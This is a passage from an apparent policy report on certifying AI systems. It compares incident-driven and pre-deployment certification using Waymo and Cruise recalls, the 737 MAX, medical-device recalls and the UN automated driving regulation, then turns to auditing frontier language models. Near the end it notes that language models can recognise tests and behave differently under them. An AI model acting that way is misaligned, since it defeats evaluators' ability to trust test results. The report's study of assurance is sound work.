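Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a crash like this. The recall applied only to Cruise, so a competitor with the same rule in its software did not have to change it. In aviation terms, the investigators found the cause, but nobody turned the finding into a requirement for the whole industry.

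The first step of the cycle also failed, because Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it judged that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted in a criminal case to submitting a false report.

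### Waymo and the freeway construction zones, 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. The first events in its later recall happened in April 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed and then updated, gives the sequence of events.

| Date | What happened |
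|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| 20 April | A Waymo safety committee begins reviewing the events and restricts freeway driving until staff have improved how the service responds to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
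| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | New software goes out, and freeway rides resume on 25 June |

The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards and slow the car if it might already be in one. It did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that there were eight more closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Wilkins (2026) adds in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that on 6 November, three days before the last of these events, Waymo had updated the software to reduce this risk. A day after those last events, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

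On 11 November the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere and on 19 November filed a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. It still had no final remedy at the end of the month. Also on 19 November, Waymo filed another recall, for intersections where police direct traffic. This followed a collision in which something briefly blocked a car's view of the officer whose directions it had been obeying (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Waymo had finished the update for this recall two weeks before filing.

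Nobody reported an injury or collision in the closed-lane events. In that respect the cycle worked, since an authority acted before a car hit a construction worker. The weakness was almost certainly latent when freeway service opened, at least in its first form. Roadworks are an ordinary part of freeway driving, so any reasonable description of the operational design domain would list them. Paoletto (2026) notes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo tests on closed courses and then in phases on public roads before it expands, so a certifier would need to know which closures those tests included. The May events suggest testing a closure that combines cones with another hazard, such as fast traffic behind the car, so that the software has to choose between them.

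It is less clear whether the autumn events had the same cause as those in May. The software might have had one weakness that the June update only partly repaired, or a later update might have introduced another.

The restriction will stay until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. This amounts to renewed approval, which raises the question of how much evidence is enough. There were eleven events in the 40 days to 9 November, or about one every 3.6 days. To show with 95% confidence that a fix has made them ten times rarer, Waymo would need about 109 days without an event at the same freeway mileage. Even that figure assumes the events are independent, which they plainly aren't, because seven cars with identical software drove into closed lanes on one day in May. The order also rules out testing on California's freeways,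 so for now the evidence must come from other states, closed courses and simulation.

### "Proven in use"

A long record without incidents can also count in a system's favour. ISO 26262, the car standard, lets a developer reuse a component without repeating all the development work if it is "proven in use". For the most demanding safety level, the standard asks for 70% confidence that relevant failures occur less than once in a billion hours. With no failures at all, this takes

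−ln(0.3) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 1.2 billion hours.

A brake controller fitted to ten million cars that each run for 300 hours a year would reach that total in about five months. Automated driving systems are far from reaching it. Waymo's 271 million miles, at an average of 25 miles per hour, come to about 11 million hours, less than 1% of the total.

The argument also requires the component and its use to stay essentially the same. After a small change to the brake controller's code, reviewers can keep the record for every function the change doesn't affect. Retraining can change every weight in a neural network, in which case the old record is for a different network.

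Waymo's school bus recall shows how quickly a safety record can go out of date. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* limits the defect to software released from 20 August 2025 until the update of 5 November. That suggests the August update introduced it, although Waymo may have changed ordinary code rather than a network. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop sign. Earlier versions' record of stopping for buses was weak evidence about how the new version would behave. NHTSA is now investigating whether the November update failed to fix the defect, and most of the known violations happened after Waymo deployed it, according to Claims Journal.

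A developer can recover part of the old evidence by running the new network on recorded drives and comparing its outputs with the old network's. This takes few resources and catches many regressions. But a recording can't show what other drivers would have done if the car had braked earlier. Recordings also cover only roads the fleet has visited, and millions of miles on city streets did little to prepare the cars for a closed freeway ramp.

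### What incident records leave out

Many incidents are never recorded. In medicine, Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies of schemes that rely on doctors and others to report side effects, and found that a median of 94% went unreported. The share is presumably much lower for crashes of driverless cars, because the cars carry sensors and attract attention. It could be higher than in medicine when a hiring system wrongly rejects applicants, because they may never learn that software was involved.

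Lupo examined three public databases, including the AI Incident Database, and found that all three depended on media coverage and voluntary submissions. Kornilova and colleagues accept that this skews which incidents are collected, and that finding no matching incident is not evidence that a planned use is safe.

Incident counts also lack a denominator. The AI Incident Database grew from fewer than 100 incidents in November 2020 to just over 400 in December 2022. AI might have become more dangerous, more people might have used it, or volunteers might have submitted more articles. The count alone doesn't show which of these happened, because nobody knows how many times the systems ran without trouble. The count also depends on how editors define an incident, since an editor could record seven cars in one construction zone as seven incidents or as one incident with six variants.

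Incident reports often lack technical detail. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that editors had classified the technical causes of only 188 of more than 750 incidents, and that the classification has to mark some causes as merely possible. It also describes groups of car accidents that nobody can tell apart using the published reports. Official filings can have almost as little detail. Waymo's June recall report attributes the construction events to software that wrongly prioritised other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, and it adds nothing under "description of the cause". The first is a planning error and the second a perception error, and another company would need to know which occurred to test its own cars for the same flaw.

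Hindsight distorts even full investigations of incidents. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, gave anaesthetists descriptions of real cases in two versions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings of "appropriate" was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. An investigator who knows that a pedestrian died will likewise find the warning signs more obvious than they were, and may write a rule against the last mistake while overlooking mistakes that did no harm. The same caution applies to every claim above that an earlier test would have revealed an error.

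Incident records do not include harms that have not happened yet. In October 2025, before Waymo opened its freeway service, a search of its passenger trips would have found no freeway construction events. The database's "issues" category partly fills this gap, but only with risks that somebody has already imagined.

### Near misses and data recorders

When there are too few accidents to learn from, the usual approach is to collect events that did no harm, because these are more common and often have the same causes. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report their own mistakes, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty from the FAA. NASA runs the system because people were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could take away their licences.

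Near misses can already lead to changes in automated vehicles. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo reviewed similar situations and recalled its fleet of about 3,800 cars, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026). NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) dates the company's report to 1 May, eleven days after the event. This was much faster than the response to Überlingen, which took years, and a company that owns every affected vehicle can also install the fix overnight.

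But this relied on Waymo's own judgement that one flooded car revealed a defect. The crash reporting order would not have required a report of any closed-lane event without a collision. Extending it to specified near misses, such as entering a closed lane or passing a stopped school bus, would give other companies and certifiers more incidents to build tests from. Companies would object that a longer list of reportable events makes the most careful reporter look the most dangerous. This is fair while the reports omit miles driven, but requiring companies to report mileage as well would largely solve the problem.

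Mandatory data recorders address the missing detail. Without the Uber car's records, investigators could not have known about the discarded positions or the one-second delay. The EU has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024, but these save only a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. They save nothing when a car drives smoothly through a construction zone. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires a second kind of recorder, which logs when the system was on, when it asked the driver to take over and when it made an emergency manoeuvre. These records show whether the driver or the system was driving, but not why the system acted as it did. To find that out, investigators need the camera images, the network's outputs and the exact software version, and a rule that lets them obtain these without relying on the company's account.

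Even when an incident has been fully recorded, the company has to find the recording among millions of hours of uneventful driving. Software can flag hard braking or a collision, but it will not flag a construction zone that the car failed to recognise. To find those cases, the company has to compare its routes with the road authority's list of closures or wait for the police to report them.

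## Which errors does each approach catch, and how can they be combined?

Pre-deployment certification tends to miss errors that nobody thought to look for. Incident-driven certification misses errors that have not yet caused harm or whose harm nobody traced to the system. The table compares the two, assuming the people involved do competent work.

| | Pre-deployment certification | Incident-driven certification | Which does better |
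|---|---|---|---|
| New technology | Can use analysis and tests before any record exists | Has nothing to learn from yet | Pre-deployment |
| Rare catastrophic failure | Can remove known causes but can't measure the rate | Usually learns from the first disaster | Pre-deployment, with limited confidence |
| Frequent minor failure | Finds it cheaply if a requirement covers it | Finds it through complaints and logs | Incident-driven |
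| Unforeseen interaction | Misses what nobody imagined | Finds it after it happens | Incident-driven |
| Misuse | Can test the misuse people expect | Shows what users really do | Neither alone |
| Deception by the applicant | Weak if the applicant supplies the evidence | Weak if the company writes the reports | Neither |
| Cost | The applicant pays before selling anything | Low at first, sometimes enormous later | Depends on how bad a failure would be |
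| Delay | Holds back good products as well as bad ones | Lets a bad product run until somebody acts | Depends on how safe the product already is |
| Who bears the harm during learning | The applicant, and people who would have benefited sooner | Users and bystanders | Pre-deployment |

### Cases behind the verdicts

A new technology has no safety record, and its predecessor's record can mislead. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, relied on software for protections that the older Therac-20 also had in hardware. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The Therac-20's software contained one of the same bugs, but its hardware kept the bug from injuring anyone, so years of use had not revealed the danger. Before deployment, analysts could have examined what the software would do without that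 hardware, but the manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors.

Smaller incidents sometimes precede a rare disaster. Concorde had carried passengers for 24 years without a fatal accident before one of the aircraft crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people. Debris from a burst tyre had hit a fuel tank. French investigators counted 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres, six of which had led to punctured tanks. Those cases showed the hazard, but somebody still had to work out how bad the next burst could be, and pre-deployment certification requires that kind of analysis.

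Large fleets are good at revealing frequent, minor failures. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation after 354 complaints in nine months about Teslas braking for no reason. The investigation covered about 416,000 cars, so fewer than one in 1,000 had produced a complaint. At that rate, a test fleet of 100 cars would produce one complaint in about nine years. This comparison somewhat understates what testers would find, because they would record every such event, not only those that drivers reported to the government.

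In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down over the Indian Ocean, injuring at least 119 people. A faulty data unit had been sending the flight control computers false spikes in its readings of the aircraft's angle to the airflow. The computers ignored a spike by holding the previous value for 1.2 seconds, but they could accept a second spike that arrived just as that time ran out. Australian investigators found that this was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Fault injection could have found this flaw if a tester had tried two spikes at that spacing, but it was clear which spacing to try only after the incident.

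Tesla's Autopilot requires the driver to supervise it. When NHTSA closed an investigation of the system in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. Testers can recruit ordinary drivers and watch how long they pay attention, but an afternoon's trial won't show how people behave after six months without a problem.

Neither approach catches deception when the company controls the evidence. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the laboratory test and reduced emissions during it. Crash records could not have exposed this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Catching such deception requires evidence that the company neither produces nor can anticipate.

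Delaying deployment can also lead to deaths. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios, and more than half a million over the long term in many. This assumes that the cars really are 10% safer. Kalra's earlier work with Paddock showed that road tests before launch could hardly demonstrate a death rate 10% lower, so an authority that allowed the cars at that point would be relying largely on engineering judgement and injury rates.

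### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft contained no neural network, and the fatal flaw was in a conventional function called MCAS. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two.

Boeing had certified MCAS through the established process. An early version could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees and acted only if a second condition, high acceleration, was also met. Boeing later extended the function to low speeds, dropped the second condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, found that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated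 function.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it quickly. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surface without simulating the sensor fault behind it. In the real failure, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, compared with the four seconds assumed in official guidance, and had called the result catastrophic.

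Deception also contributed. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with American prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. In 2022, a jury acquitted one of the pilots, the only person to stand trial.

Incident-driven certification did no better at first. The night before the first crash, the same aircraft had the same fault. An extra pilot helped the crew to switch off the electric motor that moves the tail surface, and they landed safely. Their report left out important symptoms, and the aircraft flew again the next morning. After the crash, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for switching off the motor. In December it estimated that, without a change to MCAS, about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the fleet's lifetime. It let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the change, and a second crash killed 157 people.

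The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. The revised software compares the two sensors already on the aircraft, activates only once per event and can't overpower the pilot. Estimates of Boeing's direct costs exceed $20 billion.

One failure can't show how often process-based certification fails, because hazard assessments that catch errors don't lead to congressional reports. Airliners certified by much the same process have an excellent record overall. But the case does show that readable code would not be enough to make neural networks safe, since engineers could read every line of MCAS and still misjudged how people would behave.

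### Recalls of medical devices

Medical devices offer better statistics, because regulators have authorised many of them on different amounts of evidence and published the recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had not been tested in a clinical trial, and a lack of reported clinical validation was associated with recalls.

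That association needs cautious interpretation. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, or roughly eight times as many recalls per device as other companies. Large companies may sell more units, monitor them more closely or release products sooner, any of which would raise the count. A recall may also concern a scanner's hardware rather than its AI. The early timing is partly an artefact of when the study ended, since it could only capture early recalls of devices authorised in early 2024.

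Missing validation is common among authorised devices, not just recalled ones. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) reports that 226 of 521 authorised devices, or 43%, had no published clinical validation. Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial. Some companies may have tested their devices without publishing the results.

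An older comparison of medical devices without AI comes closer to testing the effect of stricter approval. Between 2005 and 2010, the United States generally required evidence that a high-risk device helped patients, while Europe assessed whether it was safe and worked as designed. *Comparison of rates of safety issues and reporting of trial outcomes for medical devices approved in the European Union and United States* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 new devices. Safety alerts or recalls later affected 27% of the devices approved first in Europe and 14% of those approved first in the United States. After adjustment, the rate was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

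Stricter approval may not explain the whole difference, because companies chose where to apply first, and those with weaker evidence had a reason to choose Europe. If it explains a good part, its effect is still substantial. The comparison also shows that learning from incidents puts the first patients at risk. When a device reached European patients first, American regulators could see what happened to them before deciding whether to approve it.

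Recalls also undercount failures that look like ordinary illness. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested a commercial warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on the records of one American hospital group. Many hospitals already used the system, but it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. A missed alert produces no error message and the patient just appears ill, so an incident database would have collected little evidence of the problem. An independent test found it using existing records.

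### When a second kind of evidence helps

Engineers call an argument "multi-legged" if separate lines of evidence support the same claim. As with redundant sensors, they hope that if one leg fails, another will hold.

Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that the driverless bus misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. A good system always passes a certain image test, and a bad one passes 10% of the time. After a pass, the remaining doubt is

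0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 9.1%.

The company then adds a road trial that is equally good at exposing a bad system. If the two tests are independent, a bad system passes both 1% of the time, and the probability that a system that has passed both is bad falls to about 1.0%.

Now suppose the same people labelled the pedestrians in both tests, using the same instructions, and that 8% of bad systems are bad in exactly the way those instructions hide. These systems pass both tests every time. The other bad systems rarely do, so a bad system passes both about 8.04% of the time. The doubt falls only to

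0.0804 / (1 + 0.0804) ≈ 7.4%.

Nearly all the benefit of the road trial has gone, although each test is exactly as good by itself as before.

In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims…*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) formally analysed a safety argument for an idealised system, with one leg based on statistical testing and another on verifying the software. In a reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt by two thirds. They also found cases where entirely favourable evidence from a second leg lowered confidence in the claim.

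This can happen when test results are implausibly good. Suppose a design review has left the assessor 90% confident in the bus. The company then reports no misses in 100,000 test encounters, although everyone agrees that even a good network misses about one pedestrian in 10,000. If the program judging the results works properly, the probability of a clean record is about 0.00005. If there was even a 2% chance beforehand that the program was broken and passed everything, it is now almost certainly broken. Suppose also that the engineers used that program to develop the network, and that a network developed this way has only a 40% chance of being good enough. The assessor's confidence should then fall from 90% to about 40%.

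Littlewood and Wright left open how often such effects arise with real experts and systems. The 737 MAX case suggests that shared assumptions, at least, are a practical problem. The hazard rating, the simulator tests and the decision to accept a single sensor all depended on the same belief about pilots, so another document based on it would have added almost nothing. A test with unprepared airline pilots and a simulated sensor fault would have challenged that belief.

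Pre-deployment evidence and incident records can work well together because they usually fail for different reasons. Pre-deployment evidence depends on which problems engineers imagined, while incident records depend on what happened and who noticed. The two are no longer independent if, for example, a company uses the same software to drive a bus and to decide which events to report.

### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

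On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted rules that combine both approaches. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, describe two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle before sale, such as EU members and Japan, and approval in one participating country counts in the others. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to turn it into national law.

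The rules apply to systems that do all the driving within a defined operational design domain, including those that may ask a person to take over. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, lorries and buses, so the driverless bus company would need to comply.

| Part | What the company has to show | What it supplies to the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Routines for finding and fixing hazards over the vehicle's whole life, with regular internal and external audits | Some reason to trust the company's hazard list, tests and reports |
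| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Claims to test and assumptions to monitor |
| Simulation | That its tools are credible, and where they stop being so | Many variations of each scenario, including hard ones to repeat on a track |
| Track and road tests | How the real vehicle behaves | Evidence for the safety case and a check on the simulator |
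| In-service monitoring and reporting | Processes for recording, investigating and reporting events | New hazards, and evidence that old assumptions were wrong |

The authority reviews the company's safety case and, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains, audits whether the company's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. It can also demand further tests. Working papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, contain proposals for the official guidance on these checks. One would let assessors choose scenarios inside the approved domain, at its edge or outside it. Another would require the company to find the root cause of a collision during testing and, if its system contributed, show before approval that it had dealt with the problem.

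The approaches work together when, for example, the bus brakes violently for a wheelchair user who was moving more slowly than its software predicted. Sandhu and colleagues list emergency manoeuvres among the events companies must report, along with collisions, cybersecurity incidents and driving outside the approved domain. The vehicle's mandatory data recorder helps staff reconstruct the event. They trace the prediction to labels that marked wheelchair users as cyclists, and the management system requires somebody to correct the labels. Engineers then add slow wheelchair users to the simulator, check a few scenarios on the track and revise the safety case.

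The UN rules require broader reporting than the American crash reporting order. If a robotaxi drove harmlessly into a closed lane outside its approved domain, the company would have to report it, but would first have to notice it.

The rules also assume that the driving software doesn't learn in the vehicle. The approved network therefore stays the same until the company updates it, so reports from the road refer to a known version.

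#### Why there are few fixed pass marks

Earlier vehicle rules often describe a test and a limit, such as a stopping distance. The new rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting, as Japan's representative told the World Forum in March, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The general standard is that the system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful person, according to a passage quoted in the British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). The draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements, as the law firm Sidley confirms in its summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

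An earlier EU regulation on EUR-Lex states that automated driving is complex enough to require the manufacturer's documentation in addition to performance requirements and tests. A motorway lorry and a city bus also face different hazards, so a list of scenarios short enough to run on both would test little of what either one encounters. Companies may also train their networks to pass a published test, and a network that has learned to stop for the official dummy may be no better at stopping for people.

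The drawback is that two authorities can look at similar evidence and disagree. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, and it does not presume that any one method is better. One company might compare its bus with a model of an attentive driver's reaction time, while another might use crash statistics. Under mutual recognition, an approval granted in one country is accepted in others, so companies have an incentive to apply where the assessors are easiest to satisfy.

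#### When it takes effect

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, it will count as adopted under the treaty and take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but that timetable fits only the template for the other group of countries.

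The guidance will probably arrive after the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the guidance's possible adoption date. Assessors could therefore receive their first applications before they have an agreed explanation of terms such as "sufficient" testing.

Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into federal law. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until July 2027. China is preparing national rules that are based on the template but more detailed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

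#### What critics want to change

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and suppliers in the United States, supported adoption but criticised much of the draft. It objected that nobody can currently measure the standard of a competent and careful driver, and that the draft sets no threshold for sufficient validation. It considered the simulation rules too detailed because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff. It also criticised the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause" a collision, because no driving system can guarantee that.

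The complaint about measurement is right, but that doesn't mean authorities should wait for a complete set of numbers. They could require each company to put a figure on the claims that sampling can test, such as the share of wheelchair users detected at 30 metres, and accept arguments for the rest. A European Commission proposal from April moved the guidance the other way on tests of the fallback response by removing references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size. But another proposal from the same week encourages companies to give a statistical explanation for the number of people they recruit for tests.

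British critics have objected to the level of the standard as well as its vagueness. In a government consultation before the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, 56% of respondents supported "competent and careful" and 39% opposed it. Some later respondents thought the standard was too low for machines that never get tired. The Department for Transport replies that a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

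AAMVA (2026), the association of North American authorities that register vehicles and license drivers, asked for independent review of safety cases, public summaries, regular updates and an international database of incidents. These requests address the main weakness of the combination, which is that one company writes most of the evidence for all five parts. If the company's description of the domain leaves out closed lanes, the simulator, the tests and the safety case may all leave them out too. Scenarios chosen by an assessor, and incident reports from police or other companies, are much less likely to have the same gap.

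Officials were already discussing further amendments in May, a month before the World Forum adopted the rules, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs. A European Commission list from October, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), includes harmonised audits of management systems and a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan would suit a fleet like Waymo's, in which many cars can make the same mistake on the same day. The Commission also wants incident findings to feed explicitly into corrective action and a review of the approval. Without that review, a company could report a serious weakness every month and keep its certificate while officials decided what powers they had.

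Some proposed indicators give warning before anyone is hurt. Researchers tested two on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When they used the gap to the vehicle ahead to compare a crash with normal driving, the crash was rated riskier about 88% of the time. With the time left before a collision, the figure was about 83%. Telling a crash from ordinary driving is easier than predicting one. The data also came from human drivers, so the thresholds may need to change for automated vehicles.

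The United Kingdom found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and some assessments have no matching requirement. Canada, three European countries and a road safety group want stricter rules for the handover from the system to a person. Under their proposal, if the person isn't ready when the time runs out, the system would have to abandon the handover and bring the vehicle to a safer condition.

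Japan raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from reading the camera images to choosing the steering. These systems give assessors fewer intermediate results to check and investigators less evidence after a crash. The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system covering data, training and changes to models, according to papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). One advertised benefit is that authorities would not have to re-approve model updates. That would save a lot of work, but after retraining, authorities would have to rely on an audit of the company's routines instead of evidence about the new network. A safer version would exempt an update only after it had passed the scenarios from earlier incidents and a fresh sample of ordinary driving.

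The working group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029 according to GlobalAutoRegs.

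## Can general-purpose language models be certified in this way?

A language model is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. The most capable ones, called frontier models, can also act as agents, carrying out tasks by using other software. The driverless bus company could use such a model to answer passengers' questions about refunds, while a bank uses the same model to check loan documents and a criminal uses it to write fraudulent emails. This lack of a fixed task weakens all four kinds of evidence, some more than others.

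### What the four kinds of evidence become

Evidence about the organisation carries over best to general-purpose language models. An AI company can name people responsible for safety and give someone the authority to stop a release, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can cover these arrangements. But auditors have more to examine than at the bus company, where nearly all the danger comes from buses on the road. An AI company's staff may use a powerful model for months before customers see it, and thieves who copied its weights could run it without the company's protections.

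General-purpose models weaken the engineering evidence more. Developers can still keep exact versions of code, data and weights, but EASA's W-shaped process starts from written requirements and a defined set of operating conditions, and a general-purpose model has neither in full. The training text is also too large for people to read, and there are no labelling rules for what the model should learn from each page. If a test question and its answer appear in that text, the model may pass because it memorised them.

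Some design mechanisms work well. An agent without a password for the payroll system can't change anybody's salary, whatever text it produces, and engineers can use the usual methods to certify the code that checks passwords. Filters that block dangerous requests are harder to rely on, because a filter that has to interpret text is usually another neural network and may fail on the same inputs as the model. A safe state can also be hard to find. A chatbot can decline to answer, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

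There are many test results for these models, but they are hard to interpret. The zero-failure rule needs a random sample of the situations in which the model will be used, and new users bring new situations every day. Even with a perfect sample, showing that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in ten million conversations would take about 30 million conversations without a failure, and somebody would have to judge each one. A model that just met this limit would still give dangerous help ten times a day if it handled 100 million conversations daily. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it remains very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

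### What a certifier would be missing

The bus's operational design domain is its approved route. A language model's developer can publish rules about acceptable use, but customers decide what to type. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a model, and that experts hardly agree on which risks matter most. Instead of the whole model, a certifier could approve one application with a narrower domain, such as a chatbot that answers refund questions and has no access to payment accounts. Customers could still type anything, but a bad answer could do much less damage.

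A language model's specification is even less complete than the bus's. Engineers can require the bus to stop for pedestrians, although they can't define a pedestrian in pixels. The right answer to a question about a poison may depend on whether a doctor or a murderer is asking, and the model usually has no way to check. Developers publish long documents on how their models should behave, but much of the text is principles, and two assessors could disagree about whether an answer complies.

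Deployed systems change quickly, sometimes without any change to the model's weights. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list settings that can alter a system's behaviour, including the standing instructions a company adds to each conversation, filter thresholds, the tools an agent may use and the rules for sending some requests to a different model. An audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each certificate name the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers, and that it lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of them changes materially. This is sensible, but there is no agreement on which changes are material. The certificate will rarely be valid if every new filter threshold counts, but it may describe a system no longer in use if few changes do.

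The last thing missing is confidence that a model will behave in use as it does in tests. A language model can often identify a test from its wording and may then behave differently, a problem that is not expected with a pedestrian detector on a test track.

### The proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper with nearly fifty contributors, proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check companies' safety claims and practices. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social effects such as emotional dependence on AI. The group compared this list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, which was founded by one of the contributors, Sean McGregor. The list covered all the incidents except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as Waymo's cars,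 or did not cause very significant harm.

Auditors would examine the company's AI systems, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. They need to see the hardware because records of computing time could reveal a large training run that the company had not mentioned. They also need to look beyond the best-known product, because auditors who examined only a public chatbot could correctly conclude that it is well controlled but miss an internal version that staff use with much wider permissions.

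The proposal has four assurance levels. The costs are very rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Length | Main access | What it should detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through its ordinary interface, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
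| 2, moderate | Months | Safety cases, test logs, staff interviews, versions without safeguards | Careless practice, selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas nobody sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Weights, training data, any process or decision | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Highly sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
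| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Techniques that nobody yet knows | Several million dollars a year |

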